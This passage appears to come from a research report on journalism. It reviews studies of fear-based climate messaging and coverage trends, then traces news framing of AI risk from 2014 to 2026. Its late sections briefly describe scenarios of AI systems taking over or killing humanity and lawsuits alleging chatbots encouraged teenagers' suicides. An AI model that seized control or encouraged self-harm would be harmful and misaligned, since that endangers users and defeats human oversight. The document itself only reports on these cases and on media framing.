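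Someone who does see a threat goes on to judge efficacy: whether the recommended action would work, and whether they could carry it out. If the answers are encouraging, people try to control the danger, for example by getting vaccinated. If not, they try to control their fear, by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or resenting whoever brought it up. Witte and colleagues later turned this into a questionnaire that gives each person a score:

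score = perceived efficacy − perceived threat

A positive score predicts protective action and a negative one predicts defensiveness. So a journalist who makes a threat look worse without adding efficacy information (what can be done and whether it would work) risks pushing readers from action into avoidance.

Witte and Mike Allen's *A Meta-Analysis of Fear Appeals* (2000) combined about 100 studies, mostly on health. Strong fear appeals with strong efficacy messages changed behavior most, and strong fear appeals with weak efficacy messages produced the most defensiveness. The average correlation between the strength of a fear appeal and people's behavior was about 0.15, so that strength accounted for only about 2% of the differences in what people did.

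Researchers still dispute whether fear appeals lead to avoidance. In *Appealing to Fear*, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined the results of 127 papers and also found that efficacy statements made fear appeals more effective. But they found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired, even without such statements.

Health research is also hard to apply to climate change. A smoker who quits gets most of the benefit, but selling a car makes no measurable difference to the temperature. The efficacy that matters for climate change is mostly collective, and depends on whether enough other people, companies and governments will act too.

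### Small experiments and big conclusions

Early research on climate messages supported the critics of fear, but the evidence was thin. In *Fear Won't Do It*, O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole (2009) drew on two studies of images and icons and found that frightening pictures of climate change attracted attention but were generally poor at making people feel personally engaged. Less threatening images related to everyday concerns engaged people more. This finding is narrower than the title suggests, because journalists often want to attract attention.

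In *Apocalypse Soon?*, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer (2011) gave people one of two articles about global warming. Both started with the same facts, but one ended with devastating consequences and the other with possible solutions. Readers who believed strongly that the world is just became more skeptical about warming after the bleak ending, perhaps because innocent children would not suffer for other people's emissions in a just world. Skepticism fell after the hopeful ending.

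This first experiment had 97 participants, all students at Berkeley, and a second had 45 volunteers. The important result was a difference between subgroups, which takes a much larger sample to measure reliably. The result nevertheless spread quickly. Big Think's *Study Finds That Fear Won't Don't Do It* said in its headline that most efforts at climate communication "might actually backfire". The two samples, 142 people in total, were too small to support that conclusion.

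Other researchers looked for messages that work better than fear. Spence and Pidgeon varied whether British participants read about the gains from preventing climate change or the losses from failing to, and whether the impacts were local or distant. Reading about gains produced more favorable attitudes to cutting emissions than reading about losses. Participants judged distant impacts to be more severe than local ones, which complicates the common advice to emphasize local impacts.

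In *Simple Reframing Unlikely to Boost Public Support for Climate Policy* (2016), Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath tested whether Americans would support climate policy more if it was justified by its benefits for health, for jobs and innovation, or for communities, instead of by the danger of climate change. In two survey experiments with 1,675 people in all, none of these justifications raised support reliably more than the danger did. If they are right, a journalist who replaces alarming facts with a more cheerful angle may gain nothing.

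### Eleven messages in 63 countries

These experiments used different people and measured different things, so their results can't be compared directly. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, dealt with this by testing many messages at once on the same outcomes. They asked researchers around the world for ideas and received 36. Eleven remained after screening for feasibility, relevance and support from earlier research, and merging similar ideas. Outside experts then criticized the wording of each.

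Between July 2022 and July 2023, 83,927 people completed the study. After removing those who failed attention checks or a practice task, the researchers kept 59,440 participants from 63 countries. They randomly assigned each person to one of the 11 messages or to a control group that read a literary passage. One message described the consequences of climate change in what the researchers called a "doom and gloom" style. Others gave the scientific consensus, made climate change feel closer, described successful collective action, or asked people to write a letter for a child to read in the future.

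The researchers then measured four things. They used ordinary survey questions to measure belief and policy support. To measure sharing, they asked participants whether they would post a fact on social media about how much eating less meat and dairy could cut emissions. To measure effort, they let participants work through up to eight pages of numbers, picking out those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for a tree for every page a participant finished.

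| Outcome | Most effective message | Effect compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making it feel closer | Up 2.3% |
| Support for climate policy | Letter to a future generation | Up 2.6% |
| Willingness to share information | Doom and gloom | Up 12.1% |
| Pages completed to plant trees | None | No increase; several messages reduced it |

The doom message had by far the largest effect in the table, and it made even people who doubted climate change more willing to share. But it also appeared to reduce tree planting, and it reduced support for climate policy among people with low to moderate belief in climate change. A newsroom that judged its climate stories by how often readers shared them would conclude that doom messages are effective, and could not detect these other effects.

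Sharing takes almost no effort, which may be enough to explain why alarm increased it. The drop in tree planting has at least two plausible explanations. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that vivid consequences may have made an individual act like planting a tree seem futile. That is close to what Witte's theory predicts for a message with a large threat and little efficacy. But an appeal to work together also reduced tree planting, as did writing a letter to a child, and neither is a message of doom. The messages that reduced tree planting, including the doom message, were also the ones that took longest, so people may have run out of patience before the final task.

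When the researchers adjusted for time, five messages increased tree planting, including the one on scientific consensus, but some of the negative effects remained. Impatience therefore probably explains part of the drop, but perhaps not all of it. The researchers also considered whether people who had agreed to share something felt they had done their part. They thought this less likely because people willing to share also planted more trees. But people who care about the climate may do more of both, so this doesn't rule the explanation out.

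The task also limited the effect a message could show, because about half of all participants completed all eight pages and could not have done more. Average belief in climate change was already about 86 on a 100-point scale, which limited how much any message could raise it. The samples were not representative of every country, since most people came from online panels and some teams recruited through acquaintances. Random assignment still makes the comparison between messages fair, and the study is the best evidence available on how doom messages affect people immediately after they read them.

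In a linked experiment, behavioral scientists predicted the messages' effects on Americans' beliefs and policy support better than the public did. For tree planting, both groups' predictions were less accurate than simply assuming that no message would have any effect.

### What worked better than doom

*A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 messages on 31,324 Americans and measured political action as well as private behavior. The most consistently effective message described successful climate campaigns and told people that taking part would make them happier and more connected to others. It raised public advocacy, such as signing up for a newsletter or agreeing to attend a march, by 10 percentage points and political advocacy by six.

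One message closely resembled a standard fear appeal. It warned of rising seas, stronger hurricanes and failing food supplies, stressed the injustice to the poor, and offered solutions. Under Witte's theory this combination should have been effective, but it was less effective than the message that paired efficacy with positive emotions. The two messages differed in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of fear. Follow-up studies suggested that most of the more effective message's impact came from efficacy, and that the positive emotions added to it.

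The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026) slightly oversimplifies when it reports that messages focused on positive emotions outperformed negative ones across the board. One of the best messages asked people to keep America's landscapes "pure, pristine, and sacred" and warned that pollution was tainting them. It increased financial advocacy by six points and was one of the few that worked on Republicans. A message that presented climate change as a threat to the American way of life was the most effective at getting people to write to their representatives. It multiplied the odds of writing by 1.27, enough to raise the share who wrote from 41% in the control group to about 47%. Both messages describe a threat to something the reader already values and can defend.

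In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues tested the ten most-cited messaging strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six changed several attitudes by one to four percentage points, and they worked about equally well on members of both parties. None increased donations to environmental causes. According to a summary of the paper, a consensus message raised belief by about three points, more than any other message, but cut donations by about four. Purity language raised concern by 2.5 points but did not raise donations, while Goldwert and colleagues found that their purity message did raise donations. Until that disagreement is resolved, it is safer to expect such messages to change the attitudes people express than the amount they donate.

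Advocates of better climate journalism usually recommend covering health, local impacts and solutions instead of doom. The evidence for health is the weakest of the three. In *A Public Health Frame Arouses Hopeful Emotions About Climate Change* (2012), Teresa Myers, Matthew Nisbet and colleagues found that articles presenting climate change as a health issue made Americans more hopeful than articles presenting it as an environmental or national security issue. But Bernauer and McGrath found no reliable gain in policy support. In Goldwert and colleagues' experiment, calling climate change the century's biggest global health threat appeared to raise financial advocacy slightly, but the effect was no longer significant after they corrected for 68 comparisons.

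Messages about local impact worked somewhat better. Making climate change feel closer had the largest effect on belief in the 63 countries, though the same message seemed to reduce tree planting. A message about what climate change costs American households increased people's commitments to fly less and eat less beef by six points, but nobody checked whether the participants kept those commitments.

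Stories about solutions have the best evidence behind them, provided they show people succeeding together. Advice about private behavior is less promising. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* compared many strategies and found that telling people their own carbon footprint, a method that BP first promoted, did not change their behavior. Ereaut and Segnit's complaint about dull domestic tips has held up fairly well.

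Nearly all these results come from people who read something once and answered questions a few minutes later. Goldwert and colleagues tried to contact their participants again after two weeks, but only a quarter replied, too few to show whether any effects had lasted. None of these experiments gave people frightening stories week after week, as the news does, so they can't show whether repetition wears readers out.

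### Did audiences get tired?

If people were fatigued, their interest and worry should fall even though the problem remained and the stories kept coming. The pandemic was an unusual test of a related idea, the "finite pool of worry". The idea is that people can only worry about so much, so a new fear pushes out an old one.

Darrick Evensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "Finite Pool of Worry" and COVID-19 on UK Climate Change Perceptions*, used surveys of 1,858 British people from April 2019 and June 2020 and found no sign that the pandemic had weakened belief in climate change or people's sense of its risks. Matthew Sisco and colleagues (2023) examined worry and attention separately in *Examining Evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention Hypotheses*. They found that attention to the climate fell as attention to the virus rose, but worry about the climate didn't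 fall. People who were more worried about the virus tended to be more worried about the climate too. Attention seems to be limited in a way that worry isn't, so people may read or post less about the climate without caring less about it.

The best regular data on climate news audiences come from the Reuters Institute's *Climate change and news audiences report 2025* (2025), based on surveys of about 1,000 people in each of eight countries. Across the eight countries, the share of people who had come across climate news in the previous week fell from 55% in 2023 to 47% in 2025. Between 2022 and 2025 it fell by 15 percentage points in France, 11 in the United States and seven in Britain, but was stable in Brazil, India and Pakistan.

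The Reuters Institute's explanation for this fall, that television was offering less climate news, fits better than fatigue. Television was the only source to decline, from 31% to 25%, and every other source stayed within three points of its 2022 level. People who had tired of the subject would presumably have avoided it online as well. The fall was concentrated among people over 45, who rely most on television. In countries where fewer people got climate news from television, total climate news use fell by about the same amount. Overall weekly news use stayed at around 90%.

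Interest in climate news also held up over the four years, with roughly three-quarters or more of respondents in each country saying they were at least somewhat interested. The exceptions were France, where interest fell from 81% to 76%, and Germany, where it fell from 85% to 78%. These declines may reflect some fatigue, though they are close to the surveys' margin of error. People also tend to exaggerate their interest in worthy subjects, and those who say they are interested may still avoid the coverage.

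People avoid news on many subjects, not only climate change. Hertsgaard (2025), in *News Avoidance and the Climate Majority*, cites a Reuters Institute finding that 40% of people avoid the news. People who avoid all bad news will miss climate stories too, even if they don't object to them in particular. When the Reuters Institute compared what people wanted from climate coverage with what they thought they were getting, the largest gaps were for stories that inspire and stories that give perspective. Audiences wanted more hope and context, which is different from wanting less climate news.

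### Did editors lose interest?

The Media and Climate Change Observatory (MeCCO) at the University of Colorado Boulder has the longest count of climate coverage. It chooses outlets with large audiences and reliable archives, and counts articles that mention "climate change" or "global warming" (University of Colorado Boulder, 2026). Coverage fell during the pandemic, then reached a record in 2021, the year of the UN climate summit in Glasgow. MeCCO's *A Review of Media Coverage of Climate Change and Global Warming* (2025) ranks 2025 tenth for coverage among the 22 years on record. MeCCO's *Windfall war profits* (2026) extends the newspaper count to August 2026.

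The American figures come from Truthdig's *Climate Coverage Plunges, Though Crisis More Dire Than Ever* (2026), an analysis by the media watchdog FAIR. The analysis also cites a count of television coverage by Media Matters, another watchdog.

| What the researchers counted | Periods compared | Change |
|---|---|---|
| News sources worldwide (MeCCO) | 2024 to 2025 | Down 14% |
| News sources worldwide (MeCCO) | 2021 to 2025 | Down 38% |
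| Newspapers worldwide (MeCCO) | First eight months of 2025 and of 2026 | Down 25% |
| Commercial broadcast television, US (Media Matters) | 2024 to 2025 | Down 35% |
| Share of US online news mentioning "climate change" (FAIR) | 2021 to 2025 | From 2.4% to 1.3% |

In *The worrying question about climate journalism right now* (reportearth, 2025), the environmental journalist Chris Mooney examined the weaknesses of the global count. Measuring from 2021 exaggerates the decline, because the Glasgow summit had been postponed from 2020 and reporters were catching up on delayed coverage. Newspapers have also been shrinking, so fewer climate articles need not mean a smaller share of the news. FAIR's figures avoid that problem for American online outlets because they measure climate's share of coverage, which fell by almost half.

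MeCCO's count also misses articles that use other terms for climate change. A *Guardian* article that followed the 2019 style advice and referred only to the "climate crisis" would not be included. Rogelio Fernández Reyes, a member of the MeCCO group, found that adding terms such as "climate crisis" and "climate emergency" changed the total for Spanish newspapers by 11.9%. James Painter of the Reuters Institute pointed out that British articles about the government's "net zero" target may use neither search term. These omissions make the exact size of the decline uncertain, but are probably too small to account for all of it.

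Most explanations for the decline concern newsrooms and politics. Maxwell Boykoff, who leads MeCCO, thought other events had probably displaced climate stories, and Mooney listed the wars in Ukraine and Gaza and the second Trump administration among the possible causes. Painter thought the British government was paying less attention to the climate because the subject had become so contested, which left reporters with less to cover. Brulle and colleagues found the same pattern in earlier American data, where coverage depended largely on what politicians did. Grist, an environmental news site, dates the shift in attention to the pandemic.

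Artificial intelligence, among other subjects, has competed with climate change for news space. Simon (2026), in *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, searched more than 1,600 English-language outlets and found that about 10% of coverage from January 2025 to June 2026 mentioned AI, while very little mentioned climate change. His comparison doesn't show that one subject displaced the other.

Editors also cut the staff who wrote the stories. Covering Climate Now (2026), which journalists founded in 2019 to end what they called "climate silence", believes that it succeeded for a few years and that much of the media then went quiet again. It says the *Washington Post* gutted its climate team during wider layoffs, and The Nation (2026) adds that CBS did the same. Because the organization exists to promote climate coverage, it has an interest in treating the decline as a failure by editors. Editors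 could reply that they were following their readers, and publishers do have detailed figures on what people click. Surveys of stated interest can't rule out that climate stories were losing readers, and if they were, cutting them would be a response to fatigue after all.

Opinion polls are evidence against widespread fatigue, at least in the United States. In 2026, about two-thirds of Americans said they were worried about climate change, a share that had stayed steady, according to a *Guardian* report quoted in MeCCO's *It reads like satire* (2026). Anthony Leiserowitz, who runs Yale's polling on the subject, said that other issues such as the war with Iran had "leapfrogged over it", so climate change had become less salient even though people were still as worried about it. He called the result a "spiral of climate silence", in which people hear less about the climate and so talk less about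 it.

The decline in coverage also partly reversed when newsworthy events occurred. Newspapers worldwide published almost a third fewer climate articles in the first half of 2026 than in the same months of 2025. But in August, as heatwaves, wildfires and drought spread across Europe, the worldwide total was only 2% lower than a year earlier, and coverage in the European Union was 33% higher.

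## AI in the news from the 2014 warnings to summer 2026

AI was a fairly small subject for newspapers until 2014, when several famous people said it might end human life. In July the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argues that a machine far more intelligent than people could destroy humanity while pursuing a badly chosen goal. In October Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, told an audience at MIT that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat". In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Neither Musk nor Hawking was an AI researcher, but both were famous enough for editors to run stories about their warnings.

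Many of these stories came with a picture of the metal skeleton from the *Terminator* films, which misrepresented the argument. In Bostrom's account, the danger comes from a capable system with the wrong goal, and such a system needs neither a body nor any hatred of people. Readers who saw only the picture would have thought the danger came from hostile robots.

In 2014, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander parodied this coverage in *If The Media Reported On Other Dangers Like It Does AI Risk*, a Slate Star Codex post that applied reporters' habits to other disasters. One mock report says that a nuclear war could destroy civilization and could also "cause thousands of people to be put out of work". Another places a disaster-film image of a frozen Statue of Liberty above a rigorous explanation of climate change. The nuclear example mocks reporters who start with a catastrophe frame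 and drift into a present-harm frame, as if extinction and unemployment differed only in degree.

Alexander added that the media had done "a much better job than I expected". One of his readers also defended the reporters, pointing out that a journalist who checked with computer scientists studying AI would have found that most did not share the worry. Scientists in 2014 did not agree about the danger of AI as they largely did about climate change, a subject on which reporters had given doubters too much space.

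### Mostly business news, 2014 to 2022

AI coverage was mostly optimistic despite the 2014 warnings. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched everything the *New York Times* had published since January 1986, more than three million articles, for paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid online workers rated each of the about 8,000 paragraphs found. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the 30 years, and both kinds grew quickly in number after 2009.

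The share of AI articles expressing fear of losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the 2010s. But the workers marked this fear only 231 times in 30 years, and Fast and Horvitz counted a concern as present if just one of the three workers saw it. When they checked that rule on another concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the marked paragraphs did not express it. The increase is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

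Companies supplied much of the news. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen describes a 2018 study of British coverage by J. Scott Brennen and colleagues at the Reuters Institute, which he directed at the time. Nearly 60% of the articles concerned industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. The pattern was similar in American newspapers, where Chuan and colleagues found people from companies in 65% of the articles they studied and scientists in 29%.

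Chuan and colleagues also rated how specifically each article discussed a risk. Reporters were fairly specific about job losses, privacy and the misuse of AI, but vague about threats to human existence. The researchers classified the main topic of 34 of the 399 articles as "threat", a general category. Readers of those articles would have learned that someone feared for humanity, but often not how the disaster might happen.

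Coverage grew more critical over the decade, but not necessarily more apocalyptic. Nguyen and Hekman studied the *New York Times*, the *Guardian*, *Wired* and *Gizmodo*, and found that the number of articles mainly about governing AI rose from two in 2012 to 84 in 2019. Just over half of all the articles they studied mentioned at least one of four risks: biased data, surveillance, cybercrime or warfare, and false information. They did not search for extinction, so we can't tell from their count of risks whether mentions of it became more or less common.

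By 2021 the excitement had faded somewhat. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examined 208 articles published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. Benefits dominated in 46% of the articles and drawbacks in 37%. The most common complaint, found in 53%, was that AI did not work very well. Five articles mentioned mass unemployment, and only a few mentioned human extinction. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" hardly appeared, and writers who used them tended to be criticizing them.

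Benefits dominated in 58% of the *Journal*'s articles, 38% of the *Times*'s and 29% of the *Post*'s. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71% were mainly positive, compared with 12% of those that quoted nobody with a stake. Vicsek and colleagues counted university researchers as having a stake when they described their own inventions, since these researchers may also be looking for money.

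A story's subject may determine both its sources and its tone, so the link between quoting outsiders and negative coverage does not show that one causes the other. For example, a reporter calls the company when covering a product launch but a politician when covering a scandal. Even among articles that quoted only interested parties, 21% were mainly negative, because the journalists supplied the criticism themselves. The share was 38% in the *Times* and 7% in the *Journal*.

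### The warnings of 2023

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and within months millions of people had used it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. On May 1 the *New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, had left Google so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

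These warnings were harder to dismiss than those of 2014 because they came from people who had built the technology. The sentence was also short enough to print in full. But it included no cause and no specific remedy, so it was only part of a frame in Entman's sense. Reporters had to explain how AI could kill everyone and what people might do about it, or leave both questions open.

Roe and Perkins (2023) collected 671 British headlines about AI from January 1 to May 30, 2023, for *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'*. The monthly number rose fivefold over that period. They classed 248 headlines (37%) under the theme "impending danger". Another 26% explained what AI was or described a new product. Only 13% concerned helpful or positive uses, according to Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. The danger theme appeared in left-leaning, right-leaning and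 centrist papers.

The 37% includes headlines about social disruption as well as extinction. One example Roe and Perkins give is a headline about robots taking people's jobs. They also read only the headlines, not the articles. Editors write headlines to attract attention, which sometimes makes them less accurate, so an alarming headline can appear above a measured article.

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) found a change in the same direction by comparing full articles from the six months before ChatGPT's release with those from the six months after. The 5,846 articles came from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, including the BBC, CNN, Fox News and the *Times of India*. Software labeled the roles in each of about 49,000 sentences that mentioned AI. In a sentence about artists warning against AI-generated images, for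 example, it would mark the artists as the speaker and the images as the topic of a warning. These labels show what role AI plays in a sentence, which can't be learned from counting gloomy words.

Ryazanov and colleagues found that media attention to AI rose tenfold after the launch of ChatGPT. Writers linked AI more closely with danger and risk than before, and experts and political leaders became more prominent in the coverage. The kinds of threat that writers described also changed, as did the human qualities they gave to AI. Research by Sanguinetti and Palomo, summarized in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also found more coverage and a more negative tone after the launch. It found that regional media contributed most to what the researchers called AI anxiety.

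None of this shows that ChatGPT alone caused the darker tone, since the pause letter and Hinton's departure came in the same months. The headline study and the sentence study end within a day of the extinction statement, so neither measured how newspapers covered it.

### How much of the coverage was about extinction

The best estimate covers a longer period, from January 2022 to October 2024. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) gathered 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries. An AI model, GPT-4o, identified 16,312 of them as reporting a negative effect of AI, then sorted the effects by type. A single article could report several effects.

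| Type of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as overreliance and emotional harm | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

The existential share applies only to articles that reported some harm. Measured against everything the researchers collected, it is much smaller:

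7.24% of 16,312 = about 1,180 articles

1,180 / 42,853 = about 2.8%

The category was also wider than extinction and included, for instance, loss of control leading to war. However, GPT-4o missed some cases. Its sorting was mediocre overall, and Allaham and colleagues kept only the six categories in which it found at least 70% of what human readers had found. They could also collect only free articles, about a quarter of those they had located. The true share might therefore be somewhat higher or lower than 2.8%, but it is unlikely that the press wrote mainly about the end of the world.

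However, an average over almost three years can hide a short spike. The share may have been several times higher in May 2023, but the researchers did not break their figures down by month.

Existential risk appeared in about 9% of the harm-reporting articles from Europe and the Middle East and 6.7% of those from North America. Africa had the lowest share. Right-leaning outlets mentioned it slightly more than left-leaning ones, at 9.1% and 6.8%. In Oceania the figure for right-leaning outlets was 23%, but it was based on very few articles. Up to late 2024, human extinction from AI had not become a distinctly left-wing or right-wing subject. Climate coverage had a clearer political slant, with several right-leaning newspapers more likely to play down the danger.

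The two sides did describe AI's dangers differently. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, looked more closely at six countries over the same period, using a different list of risks. A category combining safety problems, failures and limitations appeared in 21% of articles reporting harms in Israel and 20% in the United States, the highest shares of the six. These figures don't show where extinction got the most attention, because the category included chatbot mistakes as well as the end of civilization.

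Within that category, left-leaning American outlets wrote about unreliable AI, such as chatbots with easily broken safeguards. Right-leaning outlets wrote about AI powerful enough to cause mass death or escape human control. The researchers noticed this contrast while reading examples but did not count it, so it is a lead for further research. Readers of the two kinds of article could both tell a pollster that AI worries them, but for almost opposite reasons.

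Right-leaning American outlets gave far more space to malicious use, which appeared in 43% of their articles reporting harms. Some of these articles accused governments or companies of using AI to promote left-wing views. Left-leaning outlets warned that AI could spread far-right conspiracy theories. If AI risk becomes a partisan issue, as climate change did, the split is more likely to start with arguments over political bias in chatbots than with arguments over extinction.

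### Forecasts, lawsuits and power bills, 2025 to summer 2026

None of these studies includes news published after October 2024, so they miss nearly two years of changing coverage before the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, and the reaction to his resignation. Simon's count of AI news runs to June 2026, but he counted mentions of AI, not how the coverage framed it.

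Two works brought the risk of human extinction from AI back into general newspapers in 2025. In April a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published "AI 2027", a month-by-month scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and improve very quickly. In one of its two endings, the AI systems kill almost everyone. Alexander, who had mocked reporters in 2014 for softening the story, was a co-author. The *New York Times* covered the scenario on the day it appeared, and Vice President JD Vance said in May that he had read it.

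In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached the *New York Times* bestseller list. The title is itself a catastrophe frame, and even critical reviews had to print it. Unlike the one-sentence statement of 2023, the book gives a cause, that companies train AI systems without being able to choose what those systems will want. It also proposes an international ban on building superintelligence. "AI 2027" likewise describes the steps leading to disaster. Both works gave reporters the explanation that Chuan and colleagues had found missing in earlier stories, though nobody has measured how often reporters included it.

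Reporters also had victims to write about by then. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, in Florida. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. The company denied responsibility. These cases suited the present-harm and accountability frames because each had a grieving family, a record of the conversations and a company that had to answer in court. Millions of parents also had children who used chatbots. Western newspapers never had a story like this about nanotechnology, and they told their readers almost nothing about the Chinese paint workers.

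Local reporters also had data centers to cover. Companies were building enormous buildings full of computers for AI, and residents objected to the noise, water demand and effect on their electricity bills. Power prices and data centers became issues in the November 2025 elections in Virginia and Georgia. The environmental share of under 2% that Allaham and colleagues found is therefore almost certainly out of date.

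Present harms probably took up a growing share of AI coverage over this period, because a lawsuit produces new hearings and documents for years, while a forecast is news mainly when it comes out. Without a count of articles from 2025 and 2026, this is only a reasonable guess.

### The complaint that coverage is a panic

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who has studied technology news for two decades, thinks journalists helped spread a panic in 2023. Writing for Freethink, she recalls a *Time* cover that read "The End of Humanity" and a headline comparing future AI to the Terminator. She traces these fears to the overlapping movements of rationalists, who try to improve human reasoning and gathered around the online forum LessWrong, and effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. A few very rich donors, including the Facebook co-founder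 Dustin Moskovitz and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, paid for many of the organizations that warn about AI. According to Weiss-Blatt, reporters seldom mentioned this, and readers needed to know it to judge the warnings properly.

The claim that doom flooded the media does not fit the counts of full articles.

| Study | Coverage and period | Attention to catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Fast and Horvitz | *New York Times*, 1986 to 2016 | Loss of control mentioned 231 times |
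| Chuan and colleagues | Five American newspapers, 2009 to 2018 | "Threat" the main topic of 34 of 399 articles |
| Vicsek and colleagues | Three American newspapers, July 2021 to June 2022 | Extinction in a few of 208 articles |
| Roe and Perkins | British headlines, January to May 2023 | "Impending danger" in 37%, including threats to jobs |
| Allaham and colleagues | 27 countries, January 2022 to October 2024 | Existential risk in 7% of articles reporting harm |

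The row that best supports Weiss-Blatt covers headlines published when excitement about AI was at its highest, and it uses the broadest definition of danger. Her description fits some front pages of spring 2023 much better than it fits AI news as a whole.

In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) compared AI news with other news from the same outlets. If there was a panic about AI in particular, the AI news should have been gloomier. They used 8,924 articles about AI, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East, and 4,000 articles from the same outlets that had turned up in the search but were about something else. Two AI models judged the tone of each article and summed up its moral in a sentence.

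About 33% of North American articles on AI were negative, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions. But North American articles on other subjects were negative even more often, at 41%. North American articles were also 15 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral, such as a lesson about risk or responsibility. This gap shrank to five points once Piper and Pearman adjusted for the region's more negative tone. So most of the difference reflects how North American journalists write in general, and a smaller part may be specific to AI.

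Most of the comparison articles mentioned AI in passing, so they were not a random sample of the news. The other regions are also an imperfect standard for normal caution, because the state runs much of the English-language press in China. Even so, the result is evidence against a panic that lasted into 2024.

Weiss-Blatt has a stronger point about what people actually read. A *Guardian* journalist said in 2023 that an article on worst-case scenarios for AI had attracted five times as many readers as one on best cases. An essay warning of "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the *Financial Times* website on the day it came out. A content analysis counts each article once, however many people open it. Suppose that 2.8% of AI articles concern existential risk and that each gets five times the readers of any other AI article. They would then receive about 13% of all the reading:

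(2.8 × 5) / (2.8 × 5 + 97.2) = 0.126

That is still a minority, but a reader could easily come away feeling that the subject was everywhere.

The content studies can't test her claim about a small community, because none of them recorded whether a source belonged to either movement or took money from its donors. Reporters should mention such funding, as they would for a study paid for by an oil company. The funding explains how some of the organizations grew, but it doesn't explain the warnings from Hinton, who had spent his career in universities and at Google. An organization's funding also doesn't determine whether its argument is correct.

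### The complaint that coverage is hype

Nielsen makes nearly the opposite complaint. He accepts that some articles are about killer robots, but thinks reporters mostly follow the industry's lead and repeat its claims about what AI can do. Besides the British figures, he cites Canadian research that found few critical voices in the established media. He also cites a review by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues of 30 studies, most of which found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing".

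There is good evidence that companies dominated AI news in the years before ChatGPT, but weaker evidence that reporters were uncritical. Vicsek and colleagues found grandiose promises in only a small number of the articles they studied, usually in a sentence or two linked to someone from the industry. Articles saying that AI had fallen short of its promises were more common. The *Wall Street Journal*, the most positive of the three newspapers, also ran articles criticizing the hype.

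The complaint fits American and British coverage less well after 2022, and Nielsen acknowledges that most of his evidence is older than that. It may fit coverage elsewhere better. Piper and Pearman found that coverage in China, India and the Middle East put more emphasis on innovation and cooperation, and that few articles on AI there were negative. But a positive article can still be critical, and Piper and Pearman did not check whether reporters had tested the claims they printed.

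Both complaints can be true of the same article. Nielsen uses the 2018 British research to show that industry led the coverage, while Roe and Perkins cite the same research group for the claim that British media dwelt on sensational threats to humanity. One headline that Roe and Perkins classed as "impending danger" reported that Musk was planning TruthGPT, a rival to ChatGPT, and was warning of "annihilation". It would also have counted as a story about an industry product, because it publicised Musk's plans along with his warning. To address either complaint, the reporter would have had to ask Musk how the annihilation might happen and why his own product would make it less likely.

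## What experiments show about messages on AI catastrophe

Since 2018 a few researchers have given people messages about AI's dangers and questioned them afterward. A warning can raise people's estimate of the danger a little, and it doesn't seem to make them care less about AI's present harms. Hardly anyone has tested whether it helps people understand the danger better.

### Early tests of the progress and Pandora's box frames

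One of the first experiments appears in Obozintsev's *From Skynet to Siri* (2018), a master's thesis at the University of Delaware. Obozintsev made four versions of a *New York Times* article about software that recognizes human emotions. One stressed benefits, such as better medical treatment, and another dangers, such as insurers raising fees for customers who seem depressed. A third included both, and the fourth neither. The 176 student participants then answered questions about their emotions, AI's safety and its effect on society.

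Which version of the article students read made almost no difference. The only statistically significant result was that students felt more hopeful and enthusiastic after reading about benefits and dangers together. Obozintsev ran three tests on each of 12 outcomes, and 36 tests would produce one or two such results by chance, so this may be one of them. The dangers in the article were also fairly mild. But when Obozintsev asked what AI brought to mind, many students wrote about robots taking over the world, whichever version they had read.

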